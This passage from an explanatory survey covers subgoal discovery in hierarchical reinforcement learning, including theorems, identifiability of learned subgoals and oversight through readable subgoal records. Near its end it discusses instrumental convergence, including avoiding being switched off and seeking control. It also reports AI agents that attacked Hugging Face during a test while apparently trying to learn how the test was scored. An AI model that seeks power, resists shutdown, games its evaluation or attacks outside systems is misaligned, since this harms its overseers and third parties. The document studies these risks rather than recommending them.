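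There is some evidence that acting through subgoals helps with more than exploration. Kobayashi and colleagues' agent apparently needed long-lasting codes to build on its early successes. So an agent can explore well enough and still fail to learn, at least when rewards are rare and each success involves many decisions.

If subgoals help mainly with exploration, a designer doesn't have to keep the full hierarchy after training. The agent can use subgoals to gather experience, then reconsider them at every step or train a flat policy on that experience. Either change would reduce the permanent loss, but a flat policy would also remove the subgoals that a person might want to inspect.

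### Adding the cost of discovery

An agent that finds its own subgoals also has to make up for the training steps spent finding them. Suppose discovery takes 10 million steps, and each later task takes 1.5 million steps instead of 2 million. The agent saves half a million steps per task, so it needs 20 tasks to make up for discovery. For a single task, it would use 11.5 million steps, compared with 2 million for a flat agent.

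Published comparisons, such as the DIAYN experiments, often leave out the training spent on discovering subgoals. This makes hierarchical learning appear to need less training than it does for anyone with one task and a real robot. When discovery happens during the task, its share of the training is harder to measure and usually appears as a slower start.

The saving also depends on later tasks resembling those that the subgoals suit. If a set of options speeds up 19 tasks but excludes the solution to the twentieth, the loss grows for as long as the agent works on the twentieth. The regret bounds do not cover this risk, because they take the options and the task as given. Fruit and Lazaric, and Drappo and colleagues, suggest using such bounds as objectives for discovering options that reduce regret. Any guarantee would then also have to cover how the discovery algorithm chooses subgoals.

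## What has been proved about the subgoals that algorithms find?

The regret bounds describe how quickly an agent can learn with options it already has. Other theorems concern the choice of options and subgoals. They bound planning time, exploration time or lost reward, and each holds only under particular assumptions.

### Choosing options for faster planning

An agent plans when it uses a model of its environment, rather than new experience, to work out what to do. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) studies planning by value iteration, the method of repeated sweeps that Sutton and colleagues used in the four rooms. The problem is to find the smallest set of options that makes the values accurate within a given number of sweeps.

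Jinnai and colleagues first had to restrict the options, so they concentrated on point options, which start in one particular state and end in another. Without a restriction, the best choice would be a single option whose policy already solves the whole task. An unrestricted option can also take unrelated routes from different starting states, so even a short list of options can contain many behaviours.

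In the seven-state graph with two rooms, suppose the goal is G. A and B are four moves away, so planning with single moves takes four sweeps. Adding an option from C to G reduces this to two. If three sweeps are acceptable, a single option from C to G, from C to E or from D to G is enough, so the smallest set of options is not always unique. The four-rooms grid also had several optimal sets, and the researchers picked one arbitrarily to display.

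Their main theorem is that this problem is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give fast algorithms for a large class of other problems, including many that researchers have tried and failed to solve quickly. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item, which is known to be NP-hard. It uses an environment with many starting states, each leading to one or more gateways. Every gateway is two moves from the goal, so every starting state is three moves away. To plan in two sweeps, the agent needs options from enough gateways to the goal that every starting state is next to at least one of them. Other kinds of option never reduce the number needed. The gateways correspond to the sets and the starting states to the items,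 so a fast way to find the fewest options would also give a fast way to solve set cover.

Finding a set only slightly larger than the minimum is also hard. Suppose n is the size of the problem and every action is deterministic. Unless all those other problems also have fast algorithms, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set smaller than roughly log n times the minimum. When outcomes are random, the factor is only slightly less than n, under a similar assumption. Returning every candidate option already achieves a factor of about n.

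Jinnai and colleagues' own approximation algorithm, A-MOMI, comes close to these limits:

1. It calculates how many sweeps each state would need if there were an option from each other state to the goal.
2. For each possible starting point of an option, it lists the states that the option would bring within the allowed number of sweeps.
3. It uses a standard approximation for set cover to choose starting points whose lists together include every state.

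A-MOMI always meets the limit on sweeps. If actions are deterministic, it uses at most about log n times the smallest possible number of options. A companion algorithm, A-MIMO, takes a fixed number of options k and tries to minimise the sweeps. Its error factor grows with how many times you must take the logarithm, starting from k, before the result is 1 or less. With logarithms to base 2, that count is only 4 for k = 65,536.

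Both guarantees assume a single goal that every optimal policy eventually reaches, and an exact model of what each option does. The algorithms have to solve the task before they can choose the options, so they take longer than planning without options. Jinnai and colleagues recommend using the algorithms as a standard for judging faster methods. In the four rooms, the best options started close to the doorways, and options based on betweenness were nearly as good, especially when there were few options.

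NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, so an algorithm may still find the best options quickly in a particular building. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cautions that these results cover value iteration alone, which is only part of what makes planning faster. A set of options that is good for planning may also be poor for learning, as doorway options can be.

### What covering options guarantee

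The covering options of Jinnai and colleagues, which link the two ends of an environment, come with a theorem about exploration. In a graph with n states, an agent that moves at random has an expected cover time of at most about

n² ln n / λ₂,

where λ₂ is the algebraic connectivity. After the algorithm adds a pair of options, the bound becomes

n² ln n / (λ₂ + F), with F = (v₁ − v₂)² / (6/(λ₃ − λ₂) + 3/2).

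Here v₁ and v₂ are the highest and lowest values in the second eigenvector, and λ₃ is the next eigenvalue. F is positive whenever λ₃ is larger than λ₂, so the bound falls. This matters for learning because an agent that moves at random takes, on average, no more steps to reach any goal than the expected cover time.

The theorem proves only that an upper bound on the expected cover time falls, although the paper's abstract describes the options as provably reducing the number of steps. Adding a link can lengthen the actual cover time, an effect known as Braess's paradox. The bound is also very loose. For the four rooms, with about 100 squares, it is around 2 million steps without options and 700,000 with eight covering options, each more than 1,000 times the actual expected cover time.

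The theorem assumes that the agent knows the whole graph, can reverse every move and chooses among its links with equal probability. It also assumes that the second eigenvalue is unique. This is false for an open square grid, because the eigenvector that varies from left to right has the same eigenvalue as the one that varies from top to bottom. In that case no single added link can raise the connectivity, though several together can.

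Nobody has found a fast way to choose the options that minimise cover time itself. Jinnai and colleagues note that researchers believe this problem is NP-hard but have not proved it. Maximising the algebraic connectivity is known to be NP-hard, so their algorithm adds one link at a time.

### Options for a series of tasks

Brunskill and Li (2014), in *PAC-inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first formal analysis of how options affect sample complexity. Sample complexity measures how fast an agent learns, usually by counting the steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best policy. They also estimated how much options could reduce sample complexity for a lifelong agent, which meets one task after another, and used their analysis to design a greedy algorithm for discovering options.

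That algorithm is designed to minimize total sample complexity, but an analysis of learning with options doesn't show that a greedy search will find the best ones. Jinnai and colleagues show that greedy search can miss the best options for planning, using an example similar to this one. Two corridors meet at a junction two moves from the goal, and the far end of each corridor is two moves from the junction, so planning takes four sweeps. The best single option runs from the junction to the goal and reduces this to three. The best pair has one option starting in each corridor, one move before the junction, and reduces it to two. A greedy algorithm picks the junction option first, and adding one more option then can't bring planning below three sweeps.

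Brunskill and Li's bounds also treat the agent's problem as an SMDP. They don't directly show how the agent compares with a flat agent that counts elementary steps, so it's harder to tell how much an agent gains from its options.

Choosing options for many tasks is no easier than choosing them for one. Jinnai and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of options that keeps the average number of sweeps low across a distribution of tasks. Even that set would suit future tasks only if they came from the same distribution.

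### How much reward latent goals can lose

When an agent chooses its goals in a learned space, there may be useful behaviours that no goal produces. In *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) bound the reward an agent can lose this way. Their agent chooses a goal every c steps. They compare the best policy it can follow using those goals with the best it could follow if the high-level policy could select any behaviour for the next c steps.

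The loss depends on how closely the goals can reproduce other behaviours. Take any starting state and any way of acting for c steps. The theorem requires some goal that makes the low-level policy visit nearly the same states with nearly the same probabilities. The remaining difference, ε, is an average over the c steps, with extra weight on the last. At each step it measures the largest gap between the probabilities that the two behaviours assign to any event. The return lost from any state is then at most

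2γRε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ)),

where R is the largest absolute reward.

If γ is 0.99 and R is 1, returns can range from −100 to 100. With ε = 0.01 and a new goal every ten steps, the loss is at most about 21. With a new goal at every step, the limit is 198, almost the entire range, so the guarantee is almost useless even though the goals reproduce every action's effects to within 1%. A longer interval lowers the limit for the same ε but makes a small ε harder to achieve, because the goals have to reproduce whole ten-step behaviours rather than single actions.

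Nachum and colleagues turned this condition into a training objective for two networks. One gives each state a position in the goal space. The other takes a state and a behaviour and predicts where in that space the behaviour will lead. The guarantee also requires a change to the subgoal reward, which becomes

−D(f(s′), g) + log ρ(s′) − log P(s′),

where D is a distance, f(s′) is the position of the new state, ρ(s′) is how common that state is overall and P(s′) is how likely it is under the current behaviour. The first term is the usual negative distance to the goal.

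The theorem requires a small error for every state and every behaviour, but training reduces only the average error on states from the agent's stored experience. A trained network could therefore have a low average error but make large errors in a part of the building the agent has never visited, and the limit would not hold there. Training also represents each behaviour as a fixed sequence of actions, which leaves out behaviours that react to what happens.

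*Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, in deterministic environments, an agent can restrict its subgoals to states it can reach within k steps and still follow the best hierarchical policy. Here, k is the number of steps between the high-level policy's choices of subgoal. The agent can't reach a more distant subgoal before the next choice, so the policy can instead select the state where the agent would be after k steps. When actions have random outcomes, the restriction can reduce the return, but the paper proves a limit on this loss that depends on how the environment responds to actions.

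Both results compare the best available policies, so they don't limit the losses of an agent that is still learning or has settled on a poor policy. HRAC, for example, uses this kind of restriction but never solved Ant Fall.

### Regions whose states behave alike

A subgoal can be a region of states instead of a single state. *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2023) presents GARA, an algorithm that divides all the states into regions and refines them as the agent learns. The high-level policy chooses a region, and the low-level policy tries to reach it.

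GARA looks for regions with a reachability property. Let R(G, G′) be the set of states where the agent could be after k steps if it starts anywhere in region G and aims for region G′. The property requires R(G, G′) to lie either wholly inside G′ or wholly outside it, so the agent reaches G′ from either every state in G or none.

Suppose a room has four rows and two columns of squares. The top two rows open on the right into a second room, and a wall blocks the bottom two. GARA starts by treating the first room as one region. An agent that aims for the second room moves right for two steps. It gets there if it starts in the top rows but stops at the wall if it starts in the bottom rows, so some of the states it reaches are inside the target and some are outside.

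This violates the property, so GARA splits the first room into an upper and a lower half and checks each. Every state in the upper half leads to the second room, and no state in the lower half does. The agent can get from any square in the lower half to the upper half by moving up two squares, so the high-level policy can now send it there first.

The lower half satisfies the property even though every attempt to reach the second room from there fails. The property therefore guarantees consistency within a region, but not that the agent can reach its target.

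GARA can't observe the outcome from every state in a region, so it relies on a learned forward model, a neural network that predicts where the agent will be after k steps, given its current state and target region. A verification tool called Ai2 calculates an approximate range for all the network's predictions from a whole region. If the range is partly inside the target and partly outside, GARA splits the region and repeats the check.

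The verification covers the network's predictions, which may not match the real environment. If the network wrongly predicts that the agent can pass through the wall, GARA may not split the room. GARA also checks only pairs of regions that the agent has tried to move between, and the low-level policy may change after a check. Zadem and colleagues do not prove that the final regions have the property in the real environment.

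In a U-shaped maze, averaged over 20 runs, GARA learned almost as well as an agent with hand-made regions, while HIRO did not solve the task in the same time. GARA's learned regions were boxes on the map, some of which also specified the direction of movement. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a later system, STAR, which adds a third level to GARA. The top level chooses a region, and the middle level chooses more specific subgoals on the way to it.

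### Regions that people supply

Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2021), in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, obtained stronger guarantees by having the user specify the regions. In a building, the user might mark the area around each doorway. The agent learns options that take it from one region to another and plans as if each region were a single state.

This simplification ignores differences within a region. A robot that can't reverse may be in the right doorway but facing the wrong way, so the next option takes much longer. The algorithm that Jothimurugan and colleagues analyse, R-AVI, deals with this by assuming the worst starting state in each region. Compared with the best policy that uses the same options, it loses at most

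((1 − γ)ε_R + Nε_T) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ − Nε_T)).

N is the number of regions. Suppose the agent follows the same option from two different points in the same region. ε_R is the largest possible difference in its reward, and ε_T is the largest possible difference in its discounted probability of reaching any given region. The theorem requires Nε_T to be less than 1 − γ.

This requirement is strict. With ten regions and γ = 0.99, ε_T has to be below 0.001. Suppose an option always reaches the next doorway, but takes 10 steps from one side of the starting region and 11 from the other. The discounted probabilities are then 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 and 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895, and their difference of 0.009 is about nine times the limit.

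A second theorem puts the same limit on the loss relative to the best policy of any kind. It applies when the outcome of every action is certain and the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal region. The user's regions must also be bottlenecks, meaning that every route from the start to the goal passes through a sequence of them. In the earlier example of a building with two doors and a hatch, leaving out the hatch would break this condition, because the shortest route goes through it.

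Jothimurugan and colleagues treat the theorems mainly as advice on choosing regions, and their experiments support that advice. The experiments used a more practical algorithm, A-AVI, which has no guarantee and plans with average outcomes instead of the worst case. In mazes of 9 and 16 rooms, a region's small size mattered more than whether it was a bottleneck. Small regions at the doorways gave the highest return, small regions in the room centres led to faster learning but longer routes, and regions covering whole rooms did badly.

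They also tried 20 randomly placed regions in the nine-room maze. The agent needed much more experience but still did far better than HIRO. No user chose these regions, but they may not be bottlenecks, so the second theorem does not generally apply to them.

### Uniqueness, meaning and safety

A limit on planning time or lost reward isn't enough to predict or check an agent's subgoals, because none of these theorems guarantees that only one set of subgoals is suitable. The planning problem can have several equally good answers, and covering options depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. For latent goals, rotating the entire goal space changes every vector but not the distances between them, so the behaviour and the limit on lost return stay the same.

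GARA's property also allows more than one way to divide the environment into regions. If actions are deterministic and the low-level policy is fixed, making every state its own region always satisfies the property, because the agent can reach only one state after k steps. Treating the whole environment as a single region satisfies it too. The regions that GARA finds between these extremes depend on where it starts, which targets the agent has tried and how the algorithm splits a region.

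The theorems don't guarantee that people will understand the subgoals either. Nachum and colleagues treat a goal as an identifier for a behaviour, so the goal need not describe a recognisable state. GARA's boxes are easy to draw on a map because the agent's observations are positions and velocities, but the property proved for them could also hold for regions in a space that nobody knows how to interpret. People can understand R-AVI's regions because people chose them.

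Safety depends on what happens along the way, but these guarantees mostly concern where the agent ends up, how long it takes or how much reward it collects. GARA checks the agent's position after k steps but not the states it passes through. R-AVI's second theorem assumes that only reaching the goal brings a reward, so a collision on the way lowers the reward only if it delays or stops the robot.

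Penalizing collisions helps, but a limit on total loss may still allow many collisions. In the ten-step example for latent goals, the limit of 21 allows about 20 early collisions with a penalty of 1 each. The evidence for Tse and colleagues' reward-aware options is experimental, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid a hazard. A safety guarantee would have to constrain every state on the route, as well as the subgoal at the end.

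| Method | Promise | Main assumptions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MOMI | Planning within a set number of sweeps, with close to the fewest options if outcomes are certain | One goal, an exact model and point options | Whether the options help with learning or other goals |
| Covering options | A lower upper bound on expected cover time | A known graph, reversible moves, random behaviour and no tied eigenvalue | Whether the true cover time falls, and what dangers lie on the route |
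| Brunskill and Li's analysis | Bounds on sample complexity when learning with options | Decisions that form an SMDP | Whether greedy discovery finds the best set |
| Near-optimal representations | A limit on the return lost through latent goals | Goals that closely reproduce every behaviour, and the best high-level policy | Errors in unfamiliar states, and what each goal means |
| Adjacency constraint | No loss from using only nearby subgoals | Certain outcomes; random ones allow a limited loss | Whether the agent learns the best policy |
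| GARA | Regions whose states all reach a target or all miss it, according to a learned model | An accurate forward model and a stable low-level policy | Whether the agent can reach the target, and by what route |
| R-AVI | A limit on lost return | User-supplied regions with nearly interchangeable states | How to find the regions, and what happens between them |

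## Can anyone predict which subgoals an agent will find?

Even with a complete map of the environment and a fixed discovery rule, it is not always possible to predict which subgoals an agent will find. Many rules have more than one correct answer, and the answer can change if the environment changes slightly or the agent explores it differently. There is also no agreed standard for which subgoals an ideal algorithm should find. Klissarov and colleagues write that it is "still not clear what constitutes good structure".

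### Answers with equal scores

DIAYN, which rewards skills that a classifier can tell apart, gives a simple example. Suppose a robot has learned eight skills, where skill 1 is walking north and skill 2 is walking south. If the two skills swap labels and the classifier swaps them too, every reward stays the same. All 8! = 40,320 ways to assign the labels earn the same reward, so nobody can know in advance that "skill 1" will mean north. This does little harm if someone watches and names each skill after training, but the names will not carry over to the next run.

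Ties can also change where the agent goes. Suppose states 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a ring in that order. The eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian are 0, 2, 2 and 4. The repeated eigenvalue has two independent eigenvectors, and valid choices include (1, 0, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −1, −1).

Both lists satisfy the definition. In the first, state 1 differs from each of its neighbours by 1, and these differences add up to 2 × 1. In the second, it differs from state 2 by 0 and from state 4 by 2, which gives the same total. But the two lists produce different eigenoptions. The first list leads to state 1, and its reverse leads to state 3. The second stops at either state 1 or state 2, and its reverse stops at either state 3 or state 4. Infinitely many other mixtures are also valid, and the layout gives no reason to prefer any of them, because a ring looks the same from every state.

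The seven-state graph also has a repeated eigenvalue, at 3, but its second and third eigenvectors are unique apart from their signs, so the first few eigenoptions can be predicted from the graph. An agent that learns the eigenvectors with a neural network may still find different options (Gomez, Bowling and Machado, 2023, *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*). The training objective introduced in 2019 scores all the network's outputs together, and it gives the same total to the true eigenvectors and to any mixture of them produced by rotation.

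For example, mixing the second and third eigenvectors of the seven-state graph in equal parts gives about

(0.21, 0.21, 0.62, 1, −0.20, −0.91, −0.91)

for states A to G. The option now leads to the doorway, and its reverse leads to F or G. With the true second eigenvector, the two options led to the far ends of the two rooms. The network has no reason to prefer the true pair, since the pair of mixtures has the same total score, about 1.85.

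A revised objective from 2021 makes the true eigenvectors the only optimal solution, but training can still settle on a mixture of them. Which mixture depends on the network's starting weights and settings. Researchers had chosen these settings by comparing the results with the true eigenvectors, which nobody has in a new environment. In a grid of 64 rooms, Gomez and colleagues found that the mixtures had more peaks and troughs than the true eigenvectors, and in irregular places. Options that follow the mixtures tend to be shorter, so the agent explores less.

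### Removing the ambiguity

Gomez and colleagues designed an objective that trains the outputs in order. Each output must differ from the ones before it, but this requirement does not change the earlier outputs. The first output is therefore trained as if it were the only one, and the second as if the first were fixed. They prove that the sorted, unmixed eigenvectors are the only stable result of training, as long as no eigenvalue repeats. Eigenvalues do repeat on the ring, so the method would still have no unique solution there.

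They tested it in 12 grids, training 60 networks in each. They measured accuracy with cosine similarity, which is 1 when a learned eigenvector matches the true one exactly. When the networks received coordinates, the average similarity was above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 grids. The 2021 objective scored only 0.30 and 0.38 in the two smallest mazes.

The exception was a symmetrical grid of four rooms, where the new method scored 0.84. The grid's second and third eigenvalues agree to four decimal places (0.0540), so the networks may have found mixtures of the two eigenvectors that are just as correct as the eigenvectors they were compared with. This can't be the whole explanation, because the method still scored 0.99 on another grid with several matching pairs of eigenvalues. Gomez and colleagues do not give a cause.

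Near-ties can cause trouble as well. Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that keeps the first k eigenvectors and uses them to estimate the value of each state. Imperfect training adds an error of at most

‖v‖ √(2ε / (λₖ₊₁ − λₖ)),

where ‖v‖ is the overall size of the true values, ε is how far training fell short of the best score, and the λs are the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. If ε is 0.001 and the gap between the eigenvalues is 0.2, the added error is at most 10% of ‖v‖. If the gap is 0.002, the limit is 100%, which guarantees almost nothing. The bound concerns values and not subgoals, but a small gap is a problem for both, because a mixture of two eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues scores almost as well as either one alone.

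For skills, the closest result comes from Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*. They analyse contrastive successor features, Zheng and colleagues' simpler alternative to METRA. As in METRA, each skill is a direction in the space of features that a network φ learns. Reizinger and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

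φ(o) = As,

where o is what the agent observes, s is the true state of the environment and A is a fixed but unknown matrix. The network then recovers the true features, such as a robot's position, up to a linear transformation. The main conditions are:

- the skills point in enough different directions to cover the whole space;
- each skill moves the agent mostly in its own direction, with a particular pattern of random variation;
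- over all the skills, the agent moves equally often in every direction, and always by the same distance;
- an ideal classifier could tell from a single step which skill produced it;
- training reaches the best possible score;
- no two states produce the same observation.

These conditions are hard to meet. A robot beside a wall, for instance, can't move equally often in every direction. Reizinger and colleagues argue that the conditions are realistic, but their evidence for the second and third conditions is about the features that networks learned, while the theorem requires those conditions to hold for the true features.

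Reizinger and colleagues also tested the result on simulated robots. When the network received the robot's state directly, a linear map from its features recovered the true state accurately. With camera images, the map still recovered the state well but was less accurate about changes from one step to the next. A small fixed set of skills gave worse results because the robot saw too little of its environment. They say more research is needed to establish whether the result holds more widely.

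Even when the theorem holds, it identifies the features but not the individual skills. Suppose a robot moves around a floor, and in one run A leaves its coordinates unchanged. The skill (1, 0) then rewards moving east. In another run, A might turn (x, y) into (y, −x), and the same skill would reward moving north. Both runs contain a skill for every direction, so a person could predict that the robot will learn to move in all directions, but not which direction each skill vector will produce.

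### One new passage

A small change to the environment can remove one subgoal and create others. Suppose builders open a passage between B and F in the seven-state graph, giving the two rooms a second connection:

| State | Betweenness before | Betweenness after | Second eigenvector before | Second eigenvector after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.53 |
| C | 8 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
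| D | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 2.5 | −0.73 | −0.69 |
| F | 0 | 4 | −1 | −0.53 |
| G | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

D had the highest betweenness in the graph, but now has less than either of its neighbours. The doorway has not changed, but most of the shortest paths between the rooms now use the new passage. For example, the route from A to G used to take four moves through C, D and E, and now takes three through B and F.

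The new subgoals depend on how the algorithm handles ties, a detail that might have seemed unimportant. B and F have equal scores and are next to each other, so neither scores higher than all its neighbours. An algorithm that requires a strictly higher score finds no subgoals, while one that accepts ties finds both B and F.

Q-Cut, which looks for the set of links with the smallest total weight that separates a source from a target, also faces a tie. With A as the source and G as the target, separating the two rooms now means cutting links with a total weight of 2/3, and so does cutting off G alone. The agent estimates these weights from its own wandering, so chance decides which total appears smaller. The candidate subgoals are D and F if the algorithm separates the rooms, but if it cuts off G, the only candidate is the goal the agent already had.

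The second eigenvector changes much less. Its options used to stop at A or B in one room and at F or G in the other, and now they stop only at A and G. A prediction that the agent would head for the far ends of the building would still be correct. Whether a prediction still holds after the building changes therefore depends on the discovery method as well as on the size of the change.

### Different runs of the same agent

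When an agent builds its own map, its subgoals depend on which places it has visited and how often it uses each route. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) defines the Laplacian relative to a policy, so two agents that behave differently in the same building can have different eigenvectors.

On the ring, a small bias in how the agent moves is enough to break the tie. If the agent moves between states 4 and 1 only 10% less often than between other neighbours, the second eigenvector becomes about (1, 0.9, −0.9, −1), and the options lead to states 1 and 4. If it instead moves less often between states 1 and 2, the options lead to those states. A few chance successes early in training could cause such a bias.

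Thresholds can turn small differences in experience into different lists of subgoals. Bagaria and colleagues, for example, require novelty one standard deviation above the running average. Suppose the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.4. If novelty is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, a state can become a subgoal after six visits, when its novelty is 0.41, but not after seven, when it is 0.38. Raising the requirement to two standard deviations would exclude every state with more than three visits. Bagaria and colleagues tried several thresholds, with three runs each, but compared the agents' returns, not the lists of subgoals.

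The form of the low-level policies can also affect which subgoals an agent finds. *DDCO* (2017) presents a method that learns options from demonstrations. In one test, a simulated arm pushed an object across a surface, and the demonstrations fell into two clear groups, forehand and backhand pushes. The researchers used five options when each was a simple linear policy, but only two when each was a small neural network. An agent with simpler policies may need more options to reproduce the same movements.

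The subgoals an agent finds also depend on how its parts are trained. Kobayashi and colleagues' method found the true subgoals with a frozen base model but mostly lost them when both networks trained at once. When an agent's two levels learn together, the value of a subgoal changes as the low-level policy improves, so an early success can steer the high-level policy towards subgoals that another run never tries.

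Researchers could measure how much all this matters by training the same agent many times, matching up the subgoals from each run, and counting how many recur. There is little direct evidence of this kind. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) also learned options from demonstrations, and found that repeating the discovery process produced options that behaved quite differently. They attribute this to the fact that many sets of options fit the same demonstrations equally well. They did the work between 2018 and 2021, so it is weak evidence about newer methods.

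Gomez and colleagues measured this more precisely, though they measured eigenvectors and not the options an agent would build from them. When they gave their networks images instead of coordinates, the new method found the true eigenvectors in only 6 of the 12 grids. In the worst case, the average similarity was 0.62. Some networks found the right eigenvectors, while others gave every state the same value, which provides no subgoals. The researchers suspect they needed to adjust the settings for images. They also generated the training data by starting a random agent in every part of the grid equally often, so results would probably vary more for an agent that has to explore for itself.

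Eysenbach and colleagues repeated one of their DIAYN experiments with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and found that the seed had little effect on the course of training. This doesn't show that each run learned the same skills, because two runs can learn equally distinguishable skills at the same speed without sharing any.

Seeds may not be the largest source of variation. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studied reinforcement learning in general and found that performance varied more with the settings than with the seed in 92% of its comparisons, or 83% after removing outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two had similar effects. These figures describe returns, not subgoals, but they suggest that repeating the same settings with new seeds could make subgoal discovery look more consistent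 than it is.

### Subgoals that suit almost any task

Some researchers argue that certain subgoals can be predicted even when nobody knows the agent's task. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that unless its designers prevented it, a sufficiently advanced AI system would try to acquire resources and protect itself, because both help with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this idea instrumental convergence. His list of such subgoals also includes better technology and greater intelligence. He cautioned that the agent might still be hard to predict in detail, because it could pursue these subgoals in ways that people had not thought of.

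Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) stated part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose a robot stands at a junction. A single room is on the left, and a hall on the right leads to three other rooms. Each room offers a different reward for every step the robot spends there, and the robot will settle in the best one. There are 24 ways to distribute four rewards among four rooms, and in 18 of them the best room is beyond the hall. Someone who knows nothing about the rewards can therefore predict that the robot will probably turn right.

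The theorems generalise this kind of counting to any reward function, together with all the versions of it made by rearranging its rewards among the states. If one choice leaves the agent every possibility that another would, plus more, it is optimal for at least half of these versions. In many environments, being switched off leaves very few possibilities, so avoiding it is optimal for most of the versions.

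These results assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe which state it is in, and that it follows an optimal policy. The environment also needs enough symmetry for the possibilities after one choice to match some of those after another. The strongest results apply to agents that give distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones. If the rooms beyond the hall are ten steps further away and γ is 0.9, their rewards count for only 35% as much, and the robot turns right only if one of them is nearly three times as large as the reward on the left.

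Critics can also question the counting, because designers don't pick a reward function at random from all 24 arrangements. If they want the robot to wait in the room on the left, it is no more likely to go to the hall just because most other arrangements favour the hall. The theorems are more informative if training gives an agent aims that its designers did not intend, but even then, the arrangements may not be equally likely. The assumption of an optimal policy is less of an obstacle than it was, because *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the argument to other agents whose choices people can redirect by changing part of the agent, such as its goal.

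The subgoals a hierarchical agent finds also depend on its discovery rule. The hall is useful for most tasks and has the highest betweenness in the building, so a method based on betweenness would select it. One-step empowerment, a measure of how many outcomes the agent can bring about, is also highest there. But the first eigenoptions lead to the rooms at either end, passing through the hall without stopping. An agent can therefore fail to adopt a subgoal that would help with most tasks, because its rule selects for something else.

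Geoffrey Hinton, who developed the feudal hierarchy with Dayan, has argued publicly since 2023 that AI agents able to create their own subgoals will soon seek more control, because control helps with almost everything else. For this to happen, the agent must be able to represent control, or some state that provides it, as a subgoal. It also needs enough experience or foresight to learn that control is useful. A robot whose subgoals are positions in a maze can't aim for control in general, though it could learn to go to a switch that opens every door. A more capable agent that can represent more kinds of subgoals would be less limited, so the argument is stronger for the systems Hinton has in mind than for the agents in most of these experiments.

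Real agents can also adopt intermediate aims more specific than gaining resources or control. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a test seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Those agents were not hierarchical learners of the kind described here, so the incident does not show which subgoals an option-discovery algorithm would find.

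## Can people read and check the subgoals an agent uses?

People may be able to read an agent's subgoals once the agent has found them, even if nobody can predict them. A hierarchical agent makes its largest decisions explicitly, so overseers could read a short record of its subgoals instead of thousands of elementary actions.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning as one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an agent when people can evaluate only a small part of its behaviour. The top level takes a few abstract, long-lasting actions and delegates the details to lower levels, which learn from frequent subgoal rewards. People would therefore need to reward only the top level, and only occasionally. This reduces the feedback they have to give, but doesn't require them to understand the subgoals.

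*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) proposes interpretable hierarchical reporting, a scheme that does require understanding. It resembles a company whose chief executive reads summaries from a few managers and can ask for details from further down. AI systems would act as the middle managers and write the reports.

Suppose a person reads ten reports, each of which summarises ten lower-level reports, and each of those covers ten tasks, for a total of 1,000 tasks. The person learns of a problem in a task only if both rounds of summarising include it. If each round leaves out 10% of the problems that reach it, the person never hears about 19% of all problems.

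Critch and Krueger suggest building on existing hierarchical agents by training the lower level to report to the upper one, then using human feedback and language software to make the reports readable. This conflicts with Dayan and Hinton's information hiding, which makes learning easier by limiting what each level receives. Critch and Krueger also say it is unclear how to ensure that reports reflect reality and are not just "rationalizations".

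Klissarov and colleagues hope that readable skills will help with oversight, but note that not all hierarchical methods produce them. They compare hierarchies to layers of abstraction in software, which can make the overall structure clearer but hide important details.

The record of subgoals may also be long. Director, the agent that sets goals inside a learned world model, chooses a new goal every eight steps. In its ant mazes, it took 50 steps per second, so a one-minute episode contained 375 goals instead of 3,000 actions. Even so, a person couldn't keep up with about six goals per second while the robot was moving.

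For an audit, the record of subgoals must be readable, the agent must do what its subgoals describe, and changing a subgoal must change the agent's behaviour in the way people expect.

### Turning a latent goal into a picture

People can't read Director's goals directly, because each is a long vector of numbers. However, its world model learns partly by reconstructing camera images from its internal states, so it includes a decoder that turns a state into an image. Goals are vectors of the same kind, so the decoder can also turn a goal into a picture of roughly what the agent would observe on reaching that goal. The agent doesn't need the picture to act, so people can produce it later from a log.

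In the survival game *Crafter*, the decoded goals showed an inventory with more wood, then a pickaxe and a sword. As night approached, they showed a cave or a small island where the agent could hide from monsters. Hafner and colleagues describe Director's goals as semantically meaningful across many environments, but their evidence consists of example episodes that they interpreted themselves.

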